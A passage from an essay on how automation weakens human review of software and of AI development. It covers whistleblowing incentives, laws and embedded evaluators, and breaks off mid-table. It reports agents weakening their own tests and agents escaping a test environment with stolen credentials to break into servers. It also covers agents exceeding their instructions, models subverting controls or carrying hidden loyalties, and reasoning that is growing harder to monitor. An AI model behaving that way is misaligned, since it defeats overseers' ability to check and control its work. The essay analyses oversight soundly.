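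A signature can also settle who is to blame. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish correcting a system's errors from being accountable for them. A senior engineer with ten minutes can take the blame but probably can't correct much. Brandwine would instead hold whoever deployed an agent responsible for everything it does, even if nobody approved each step, and would limit each agent's permissions. This gives people a good reason to think before they deploy an agent, but it doesn't help them understand the code, so it could put more of them in the position that de Souza Santos and colleagues describe.

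Automated tests save the reviewers time, because a computer can run them on all 120 changes. But *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) warns that agents may modify their own tests. An agent that can't make a test pass may weaken it instead, so a firm should keep its most important tests where agents can't edit them. Tests also cover only some of the situations a program can encounter. In *Project C2*, Brooker (2026) describes an AWS technique that combines AI with automated reasoning to find rare bugs that advanced models miss. Automated reasoning uses mathematical logic and can sometimes prove that a program obeys a rule in every case, as Dijkstra wanted programmers to do. A firm could use it to check that the billing system never charges a customer twice for one order, but someone has to know that the rule matters and state it correctly.

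Reviewers and tests miss bugs even when no agents are involved. On 13 November 2026, Microsoft's Outlook was down for most of the day. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a bug in a fix it had released in July, which locked up servers only under a certain type of load. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. Woodruff takes this to mean that people had written and reviewed the software in the old way, which goes a little further than Microsoft did. If that is right, the bug got past conventional review and then went unnoticed for more than three months.

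AI reviewers could check changes that people don't have time to read carefully, and some developers already use agents this way. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with agents, then studied discussions on Reddit. Developers on Reddit coped with the load by planning more carefully, saving instructions for reuse and having agents do some of the supervision. In the earlier example, the 120 changes contain six dangerous faults, and people who skim them miss 3.6. If an AI reviewer first caught 70 per cent of the faults, 1.8 would remain, and people skimming afterwards would miss about 1.1. If it tended to overlook the same faults as the agent that wrote the changes, and caught only 20 per cent, people would miss about 2.9. These figures hold only if people read just as carefully after an AI has approved a change, which they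 may not.

A firm can reduce shared blind spots by using an AI reviewer from a different supplier than the AI that wrote the code. Choudhuri and colleagues took a similar precaution in their research. They used models from three companies to classify the developers' answers, and two people checked a sample. This worked well because the researchers had written down the rules for classifying an answer. An AI reviewer can't check a billing change against a discount that nobody recorded.

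Engineers who write software for aircraft or chemical plants have dealt with these problems for decades, and their standards have rules about who may check the work. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires someone other than the author to carry out many of the checks on the most critical code. IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, requires more independence as the danger increases, from assessment by a different person for the least critical systems to assessment by an outside organisation for the most critical. It also requires firms to consider and document whether people are competent for their particular task, including their experience and knowledge of the technology. Independence and seniority would therefore not be enough to qualify an engineer who knew nothing about chemical plants to assess a plant's safety systems.

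These rules come closest to requiring everything a reviewer needs, but they are expensive to follow and don't normally apply to billing systems or online shops. They also don't fit agents well. DO-178C lets a tool do some of the checking in place of a person, but a firm that relies on the tool may have to show that it works dependably for that purpose. That is hard to show for an agent that may approve a change on one run and reject it on the next. It also isn't obvious that one copy of a model is independent of another copy that wrote the code.

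Independence and competence are also hard to combine in one person, because the people who know a system best often built it. When Ana wrote the invoice code herself, she was the most competent person to review it but also the least independent. Now that an agent writes it, she is independent of the author and, for the moment, still competent. If Bainbridge is right, she will have to keep writing some of the code by hand to stay competent, and someone else will have to review that part.

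## Does being easier to replace make programmers less able to object?

If the billing firm starts releasing changes that Ana thinks are dangerous, she can resign or stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these choices exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when a company, club or country gets worse. If Ana resigns, her manager learns that she was unhappy, but not that the payments code can charge a customer twice. She can report the fault by complaining, but her manager may ignore or punish her.

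A manager has more reason to listen to someone who might leave, but that person has less reason to argue. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* quotes Hirschman's example of shareholders. When a company's management deteriorates, the best-informed shareholders look for a better company, and because selling is so easy, only the most committed would think of complaining. Good programmers in a strong job market are in much the same position. However, *Hirschman and Voice*, a chapter on applying these ideas to work, warns that power needs even closer attention in employment than with customers. An employer can take away the income of a worker who complains, while a shop can rarely do much to a customer who does.

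### A model of speaking up

Suppose Ana thinks that p is the chance that her managers will heed an objection and q is the chance that they will retaliate. B is the value she places on averting the harm, and L is what retaliation would cost her. She speaks up if

p × B > q × L

The numbers in the table are invented, with B and L in thousands of dollars.

| Situation | p | B | q | L | p × B | q × L | Does she speak? |
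|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.3 | 100 | 0.1 | 150 | 30 | 15 | Yes |
| Agents can do her work, and other jobs are hard to find | 0.15 | 100 | 0.2 | 200 | 15 | 40 | No |
| Agents can do her work, but she can easily earn as much elsewhere | 0.15 | 100 | 0.2 | 60 | 15 | 12 | Yes |
| She is the only expert left | 0.5 | 100 | 0.05 | 300 | 50 | 15 | Yes |

In the second row, automation has halved her chance of being heard (p), doubled the chance of retaliation (q) and raised what she would lose from it (L) by a third. Halving p alone would make the two sides equal at 15, and doubling q alone would make them equal at 30, so either change would be just enough to keep her quiet. If only L rose, she would still speak, because 30 is more than 20.

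The third row poses a difficulty for the argument that replaceable people keep quiet. A programmer who earns $50,000 more than she could elsewhere would lose that premium if she were dismissed. If automation removes the premium, the firm can dismiss her more easily, but she also has less reason to fear dismissal. Whether she objects then depends largely on how quickly she could find another job.

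B is the value Ana places on averting the harm, which may be far below the loss to the firm's customers. The model also assumes people calculate whether to speak up, but many object out of habit or duty, and managers often thank them for it. Real cases are a better guide than the model to what makes objections possible.

### Parnas and the missile-defence panel

In 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", needed software to track an attack and direct weapons against it. Parnas (1988), in *SDI*, recalls that in May 1985 the SDI office offered him $1,000 a day to join a panel on this software. He resigned on 28 June and sent eight essays explaining why nobody could trust the software.

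Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that missile-defense software would have to tell missiles from decoys when nobody could know the characteristics of either before the battle. He also argued that nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and that the war would be over before anyone could correct a fault. He had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, and knew how much the armed forces relied on such corrections. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. An outsider could have worked out that the system was hard to test, but probably would not have known how often military software was corrected in the field.

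Parnas was a professor and did not depend on the panel for his living, but he thought he was taking a risk. In an interview two years later, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he said he had expected to lose all his military contracts immediately and was surprised that he did not. He had overestimated q. Someone with the same fear and no other income might well have kept quiet, and nobody would have discovered that the fear was unfounded. Because people act on the retaliation they expect, a firm's programmers can stay silent even if it has never punished any of them for objecting.

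He had objected successfully before. In 1971 the Navy asked him to review a new computer. He found its design "incredibly inept" and joined scientists at the Navy's research laboratory to oppose the project. They needed several years to convince senior officers, because contractors and civil servants had tied their careers to it.

On SDI, he had less success with his colleagues. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, he was the first scientist hired by the SDI office known to have quit, and others thought he had acted too hastily. They said that the panel existed to explore problems and try to solve them, and that the concept was still undeveloped. The criticism is fair, since his exit also left the panel without its firmest sceptic. The panel, the Eastport Study Group, concluded in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization*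 (1986) that technology could supply the necessary computing and software.

Parnas reached a much larger audience outside the panel, as newspapers covered his resignation and two journals published the essays. *SCIENTIST ASSAILS 'STAR WARS' PLAN* (Gordon, 1985) reports that he told a congressional committee the country could have no confidence that the software would ever work. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, but its cost, the physics and the end of the Cold War would explain that even without Parnas's objections. His case shows fairly clearly that he had an objection to make because of his knowledge, and that his university post made it safe enough to make it. It is less clear whether he kept his contracts because he was hard to replace or because nobody thought of cancelling them.

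### Google and Boeing

Google employees objected in large numbers in 2018 to Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract.

The more people sign a petition, the less likely each of them is to face retaliation. If a firm is willing to dismiss ten people over it, each signer has a one in two chance of losing their job when 20 people sign, and a one in 400 chance when 4,000 do. Automation that shrinks teams removes some of this protection. The three billing programmers could object together, but once Ben has left and nobody has replaced him, only two can.

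Google staff needed little technical knowledge to object to Maven. They opposed the software's purpose rather than a fault in it, so they only had to find out that the project existed. Their scarcity probably mattered more than their technical knowledge, since technology companies were competing hard for AI researchers. Bloomberg reported that month that nine Google engineers had also refused to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive government work, and that Google had postponed it. Refusing to build something is a strong form of objection when nobody else can build it. If an AI agent could have written the feature, Google would have needed only someone willing to approve it.

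The protesters also had allies in the press and in universities, where hundreds of academics signed a letter of support. Their success was limited, because the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. In April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after protests against Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The job market for programmers was weaker by then, but some of these protesters had occupied offices, including an executive's, so their harsher treatment is weak evidence that programmers had lost bargaining power.

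Boeing employees with scarce skills and a union failed to prevent two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down based on a single sensor, and faulty readings set it off before both crashes. In 2020 a US House committee reported that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. The committee also cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on behalf of the aviation regulator. Of the respondents, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

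The engineers' expertise did not make managers more willing to act, probably because acting would have been expensive. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the new model, so managers had a strong reason to treat MCAS as a minor change. Whether managers act on an objection depends on how much it would cost, as well as on who raises it. One engineer, Curtis Ewbank, later told a Senate committee that he had left in 2015 in protest at how management handled the design. The programme continued without him. He returned in 2018 and filed an internal complaint after the second crash.

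In Boeing's case, too, information didn't reach everyone who needed it. The company made MCAS considerably more powerful during flight testing in 2016, but some of the regulator's engineers still had documents describing the weaker version. They had the authority and expertise to object, but they were evaluating an outdated design. Boeing's engineers gained powerful allies in the press and Congress only after people had died.

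### Bargaining power in 2025 and 2026

Programmers, mostly those early in their careers, have lost some bargaining power since AI coding tools arrived. Raymond and Dillon found that multinationals that adopted Copilot hired fewer technical staff, especially juniors. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in American payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly a fifth between late 2022 and July 2025. Older developers did much better. In the occupations most exposed to AI, firms adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people, while pay changed little.

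Some of this decline may have nothing to do with AI, because technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. Amazon's layoffs are similarly hard to interpret. But the reason jobs are scarce hardly matters to a programmer deciding whether to object. Someone on $150,000 a year who is fired loses $25,000 in pay if finding a new job takes two months, and $75,000 if it takes six. A fall in hiring can therefore triple the cost of being fired, even if no firm is cutting jobs.

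No study seems to have tested whether programmers report fewer safety concerns after their employer adopts AI. The closest evidence is about fear. In Adaptavist's survey, for example, about a third of developers worried about losing their jobs if they did not use AI. But someone who is afraid to refuse a tool may not be afraid to report a dangerous fault. Counting reports alone would not settle the question either, because the number should also fall if agents write safer code.

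The programmers who remain may have more leverage than before. Ana is now the only person who understands the customer records, so her managers are more likely to heed her and less likely to punish her, as in the last row of the table. She can also object by leaving a change unapproved. At firms where code review limits output, this delays something the firm wants, and her managers will probably ask why.

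But a firm with one such expert has only one person who can object. If she misses a fault or decides it isn't worth a quarrel, no colleague will raise it. She may use her leverage to get a pay rise instead. And people who were very hard to replace have often kept quiet. Parnas said scientists who knew Reagan's version of SDI wasn't real repeatedly told him, "but it is good for my laboratory". Old friends wrote to him that any way of getting more money for their research was legitimate. They may have had little fear of retaliation, but they could have lost the funding if they had objected and managers had listened.

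Staff who are hard to replace may also have a lot of money tied to their employer. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but few programmers at ordinary firms could attract that kind of attention. Being hard to replace doesn't guarantee anyone's job either. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, for example, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

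### What whistleblower laws cover

The law can make retaliation for objecting rarer or less harmful, but it does much less to make anyone listen to the objection. Most of the new AI rules protect people who build advanced AI, but not those who maintain ordinary software that AI has written.

Suppose Ana works in California. The state's general whistleblower law protects an employee who tells a government agency, or someone with authority over her, about what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law. Ana is probably protected if she reports that the billing system is charging customers twice, but she may not be if she reports that an agent has made the code so fragile that it might do so next month, because nobody has broken a law yet.

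SB 53, a California law from 2025, goes further but applies only to companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, though there are presumably more now. Any employee at these companies can report a breach of SB 53, such as a false statement about safety. Employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic risk even if no law has been broken. The largest developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief the board every quarter.

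A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, and only if the harm happens in certain ways, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. An engineer who notices a novel fault will seldom be able to estimate the harm that precisely. It is also unclear who counts as responsible for risk. LawAI thinks the phrase could include everyone who works on information security, or only part of a safety team. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The law does not protect contractors, though AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

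SB 53 makes it easier for an employee to win a retaliation case by shifting the burden of proof towards the employer. A court can also order the employer to stop retaliating while the case continues. But the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002 per cent of an annual revenue of $500 million. California's attorney general, who receives the reports, has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, so an engineer who is fully protected could still have little chance of having their warning acted on.

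The European Union protects a wider range of people. Its Whistleblower Directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, although artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be slow to apply it to AI. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the directive's protection for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act begins on 2 August 2026. People with a professional connection to certain AI providers can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to report in confidence, and should hear back within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

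However, the directive protects European whistleblowers only if they report a breach of EU law, and for now there are fewer AI rules to breach. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for many high-risk AI systems have been delayed from August 2026 to December 2027. Even after that, the AI Act regulates AI systems, so it would not normally apply to a billing program just because an agent wrote the code. Ana would have to report a breach in another area that the directive covers, such as consumer protection.

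The US proposal that would help her most is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May. It would protect employees and contractors who report that the development, deployment or use of AI poses a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security. Because it covers use, the bill could extend to a firm that only buys coding agents. An employee would have to show only that her report contributed to the retaliation, and could get her job back with double back pay.

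Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but list several gaps. The bill protects someone who reports a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however weak. It doesn't address visas, although a programmer whose right to live in the country depends on her job has far more to lose than her pay. It leaves unclear whether a whistleblower could recover shares she had not yet received. It also excludes people who test a model for an outside organisation, because they don't work for the company whose model they test.

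Definitions like these can decide most cases. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected whistleblowers at public companies who reported fraud, the US Labor Department's narrow readings of the law led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, often because the person worked for a subsidiary. Software firms rely heavily on subsidiaries and contractors, as the Japanese software factories did.

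In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which was still a proposal in late August. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, also has a section on retaliation. The draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so Californians could gain a federal protection but lose part of SB 53.

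### Works councils and unions

German employees can influence a tool before their employer introduces it. Under the Works Constitution Act, staff may elect a works council, which has to agree before the employer brings in technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. Courts have applied this rule to technology capable of monitoring people even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI can call in an expert at the employer's expense.

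A dashboard that counts each programmer's tokens would almost certainly need the council's agreement. The council could insist that the figures stay out of appraisals, so an engineer who stops using an agent because it gets the tax rules wrong doesn't look like a poor performer. But the right has limits. In January 2024 a Hamburg court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. A council also has no similar right to block the release of dangerous code.

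Most American employers can dismiss someone without giving a reason. Union contracts usually require just cause, which makes retaliation less likely for any kind of objection, including those that no whistleblower law covers. A few contracts also address AI. In December 2023 ZeniMax, a games company owned by Microsoft, agreed with its testers' union to give notice when AI might affect members' work, and to bargain over the effects if asked. Testers are among the people most likely to find a fault before customers do, so keeping them matters for safety. But the clause gives them no say over whether a game is ready to release. Boeing's engineers also had a union, and it could not make managers redesign MCAS.

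All these protections help only if someone has noticed the danger and can explain it. SB 53 requires "reasonable cause to believe" that a danger exists, and the federal bill has a similar standard. A programmer who wrote the payments code could point to the line that charges a customer twice, but one who skimmed an agent's version for ten minutes may have only a suspicion. If she thinks there is an even chance that she is wrong, the expected value of averting the harm falls from 100 to 50. Then p × B would have been 15 even before automation weakened her position, which is no more than the expected cost of speaking. Nobody at the billing firm can explain the tax module any longer, so they might not even suspect a fault there.

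## What changes when the automated work is building AI?

If a billing system charges a customer twice, the customer will probably notice even if no programmer does, but people outside an AI company can't complain about a model they don't know exists. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of experts who found that the leading companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. During that time, the companies' staff are among the few people who could see that a model is dangerous. The staff are also automating their own work, and agents now write most of these companies' code and do a growing share of the research.

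Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, told the New York City Council on 5 October that staff at AI companies no longer check AI's code very carefully. He also said that AI writes most of the code, according to *More likely than not that humanity loses control* (Stan, 2026). Coxon has worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, so he has seen only part of the industry. Other evidence supports what he said about who writes the code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's figure that AI generates half of Google's new code, and a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that some of the strongest engineers he has met hand over almost all their coding to AI.

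His claim about checking is harder to confirm. It fits what agent builders told Lyu and colleagues about changes too long to read, but Chan and colleagues say there is little data on how often AI's errors get past human review. WGAU's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that company representatives at the same hearing stressed their focus on safety. They could be sincere even if their engineers only skim the changes they review.

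### How automation could leave fewer people in control

Several writers worry that automation will leave fewer people in control of AI development. They expect AI to do most of the work of building AI, so that companies need fewer researchers or leave them out of the important work. Fewer people would then know what a company is doing and could refuse to take part, and the AI systems that replace researchers would do what the company's leaders ask.

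The best-supported claim is that AI will take over most of the work. One workshop participant had used internal tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. The participants disagreed about whether automation would transform research or level off early, but they met in July 2025, before most of today's agents existed. A year later, more than a thousand staff at the leading companies signed a statement saying that those companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". OpenAI aims to have a true automated researcher by March 2028.

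It is less certain that companies will employ fewer researchers, at least at first. Suppose a project takes 100 days of a researcher's time and AI takes over 90 of them. Each researcher can now finish ten projects in the time one used to take, so a company with enough computing power has a good reason to hire more. If AI then takes over the other ten days, the researchers add nothing, so their number could keep rising until shortly before it collapses. Chan and colleagues similarly expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation.

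Even if a company keeps its researchers, they may be able to oversee little of the work. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to leave less time for review and produce fewer results that people can read. They say researchers already struggle to understand everything today's models produce.

Companies don't need a control motive to automate AI development. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike some of the effects. Saving on pay is another reason, since standout AI researchers were already receiving packages of $5 million or more a year in early 2025.

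Leaders face a weaker check when fewer people know what they are doing. Suppose everyone who knows about a dangerous decision has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one person reports it is 92 per cent if 50 people know and 23 per cent if five know. Real colleagues influence one another, so the chance of a report from 50 of them is lower than this, and five people who know that nobody else will speak may feel more responsible. A company can also limit who knows about a decision without automating anything. But a small group is easier to bribe, frighten or mislead. A government or a new owner could also take over a highly automated company more easily, because there would be few staff to walk out.

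Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers what happens if the AI systems that replace workers obey a few leaders. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, but AI could remove that need. In one scenario, an AI company trains a system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system will then carry out unethical orders as long as they are legal. These could include an order to give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty. The managers gain a great deal of control from a decision they made to protect productivity.

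This is the most speculative part of the argument. Forethought says the dangers depend on AI far more advanced than existed in April 2025, and that AI systems won't be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because people will press for them to obey the law and ethical norms. A loyal AI workforce would also have to be working in governments or armies before it could help with a coup. But a company's leaders could use less advanced AI to release a model over their safety staff's objections, as long as they could finish the work without those staff.

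### What leverage staff have now

*Researchers United*, a venture capitalist's commentary published by Brookings in early 2025, argued that technical staff might have more power over AI than chief executives do. An accomplished technologist had told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Staff had resisted military contracts, and some had asked the US financial regulator to investigate their own company. In 2023, OpenAI employees also used their leverage to overrule the board that was supposed to oversee the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had dismissed him, and employees got him back by threatening to leave en masse.

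The commentary predicted that the builders' power would "only grow over time". This was a reasonable inference from their scarcity, but automated research would make their skills less scarce. The commentary also acknowledged that leaders control the budgets for training models, and that a single employee may not be able to stop a release.

Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the New York council that he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. He sent Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. By his account, Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. Far more people had objected to Project Maven, so comparing the two protests can't show that staff have lost power.

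*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint petition published in July 2026 by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. About a third of them, 394, were OpenAI employees, according to three researchers whom OpenAI has since dismissed.

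The petition is weak evidence that employees have leverage over management, because managers signed it too. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. An employee probably risked little by signing the same statement as the boss. The signatories also asked a government for help rather than asking their employers for a concession. Still, the petition shows that many people who build these systems, including some in charge, want a way to slow down that doesn't depend on one company stopping alone.

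Coxon's departure had more effect than most because he explained his reasons in public. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes the alarm that warnings from Coxon and other Anthropic insiders caused within days. WGAU reports that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed that AI development needed to slow down, though Amodei had already signed the July petition, so Coxon probably didn't have to persuade him. By early October the companies had a new agreement with President Trump, but its steps were voluntary and it largely left them to police themselves.

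### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked the nonprofit evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In August OpenAI also broke up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* says this is the third safety structure the company has taken apart and that OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision.

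On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use.

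OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which on 9 October it called a "breach of trust". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave few details. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that it told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

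The day before that statement, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking to The Information, which had run an article on 1 September about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They said the article had undermined their work, and described what each of them had done.

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him orally, and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote separately. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along.
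- **Balesni** had shared material with outsiders as part of the work between companies. The letter says he removed sensitive details first, kept his managers informed and understood that senior people supported him. He believes OpenAI put its near-term corporate interests before safety.
- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't act. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

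The two sides may disagree more about whether the three broke the rules than about what they did. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but the letter describes rules that were still changing. An outsider would need to see the policies and the messages to judge. Even then, both accounts could be partly true, because a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against employees it finds troublesome.

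There is no evidence that automation caused these dismissals, but they show how much oversight can depend on a few people. Besides dealing with METR, Korbak had investigated why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. A company that dismisses three such people loses much of what they know about its models, and outside investigators lose someone who can tell them what to examine.

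The three also warned that colleagues were now afraid to speak and could only guess which conduct would be punished. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and no survey of OpenAI's remaining staff has tested the claim. But unclear rules could make staff afraid to speak even if OpenAI never meant to punish dissent.

### What could replace a human objector?

Having fewer insiders would matter less if AI research needed less oversight, or if something else could provide it. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the oversight a research process needs minus the oversight it gets. Suppose a lab's work needs 100 hours of checking a week and gets 80, leaving a gap of 20. If agents raise the need to 300 hours and better tools raise the checking done to the equivalent of 200, the gap grows to 100 even though the lab checks far more. If the agents make so few mistakes that their work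 needs only 150 hours, those 200 hours are enough to close the gap.

A company could train its AI workers to refuse dangerous orders. Forethought recommends that AI research systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert hidden loyalties. Such a system could be a stronger check than employees. If 50 copies of a model have learned to refuse, a leader can't find a more obliging one among them. But if the model has learned to overlook a kind of wrongdoing, all 50 copies will overlook it, whereas at least one of 50 people might object.

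Leaders usually decide how to train the model that is supposed to restrain them. Forethought therefore wants several independent groups to test models, auditors to examine the training data and code for secret loyalties, and security measures to apply even to senior executives. It admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards, though not government oversight.

Refusing an order doesn't warn anyone else, so some people would also want AI workers to report wrongdoing. Someone has to read the reports and work out which are true. If agents carry out a million tasks a day and falsely report wrongdoing in one out of 10,000, the readers will get 100 false reports a day and may soon stop taking the reports seriously. An agent that contacts a regulator on its own judgement could also be exceeding its instructions, as agents have already done for much worse reasons.

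Companies can also audit what their agents did. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to inspect than a person's. A company can also monitor an agent continuously, which few employees would tolerate. But if one log in 100,000 records sabotage, reading a random 1,000 gives a 1 per cent chance of finding it, so another AI will have to read most of the logs. Chan and colleagues suggest testing this AI monitor by ordering a model to sabotage research in a sealed environment and counting how often the monitor catches the sabotage.

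These audits work best when a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing, but that reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Korbak and colleagues quote Pachocki, who calls the ability to monitor it "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Someone also has to notice any warning signs in time. Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York council that OpenAI took days to find out that its agents had reached the open internet, though he had left the company before this happened and did not see it himself.

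Outside evaluators should be able to criticise an AI company more safely than its employees can, because they don't work for it. On 12 September Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The three dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see. OpenAI did not end that work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, lists METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations whose staff will assess the company from inside.

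The worry about access may have been more justified. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees they are not getting the access Altman pledged. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may still satisfy the weaker commitments OpenAI made in its agreement with the White House.

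The terms differ between evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will study training, testing and internal use, under rules that limit its access. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can tell whether it found nothing wrong or couldn't look. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

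An evaluator on a short pilot still has less leverage than an employee whose work the company needs. Apollo can publish a warning, but OpenAI can presumably release the model anyway and decline to renew the pilot. Evaluators also need insiders to tell them which systems matter and what has changed since the last test. Replacing those insiders with agents would make the evaluators' job harder, unless the agents answered questions honestly and knew what was worth mentioning.

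Disclosure rules could give outsiders some of this information without relying on a company's goodwill. Toner and colleagues say that evidence about automated AI research currently comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases". The first laws on transparency in AI development don't focus on how much of the research is automated. Whistleblower law can protect an employee who discloses this information, but it doesn't help if no employee does.

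Someone has to understand what auditors, evaluators and companies produce. People now learn to do this partly by moving between companies and their overseers. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. If AI companies lay off researchers, evaluators and governments could hire some of them, which might improve outside oversight for several years. But if companies also stop training new researchers, their overseers will eventually run short of them too.

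### How to measure what is left of oversight

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation in AI research and its effects. Six relate most directly to who still understands the work and can control it.

| What to measure | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
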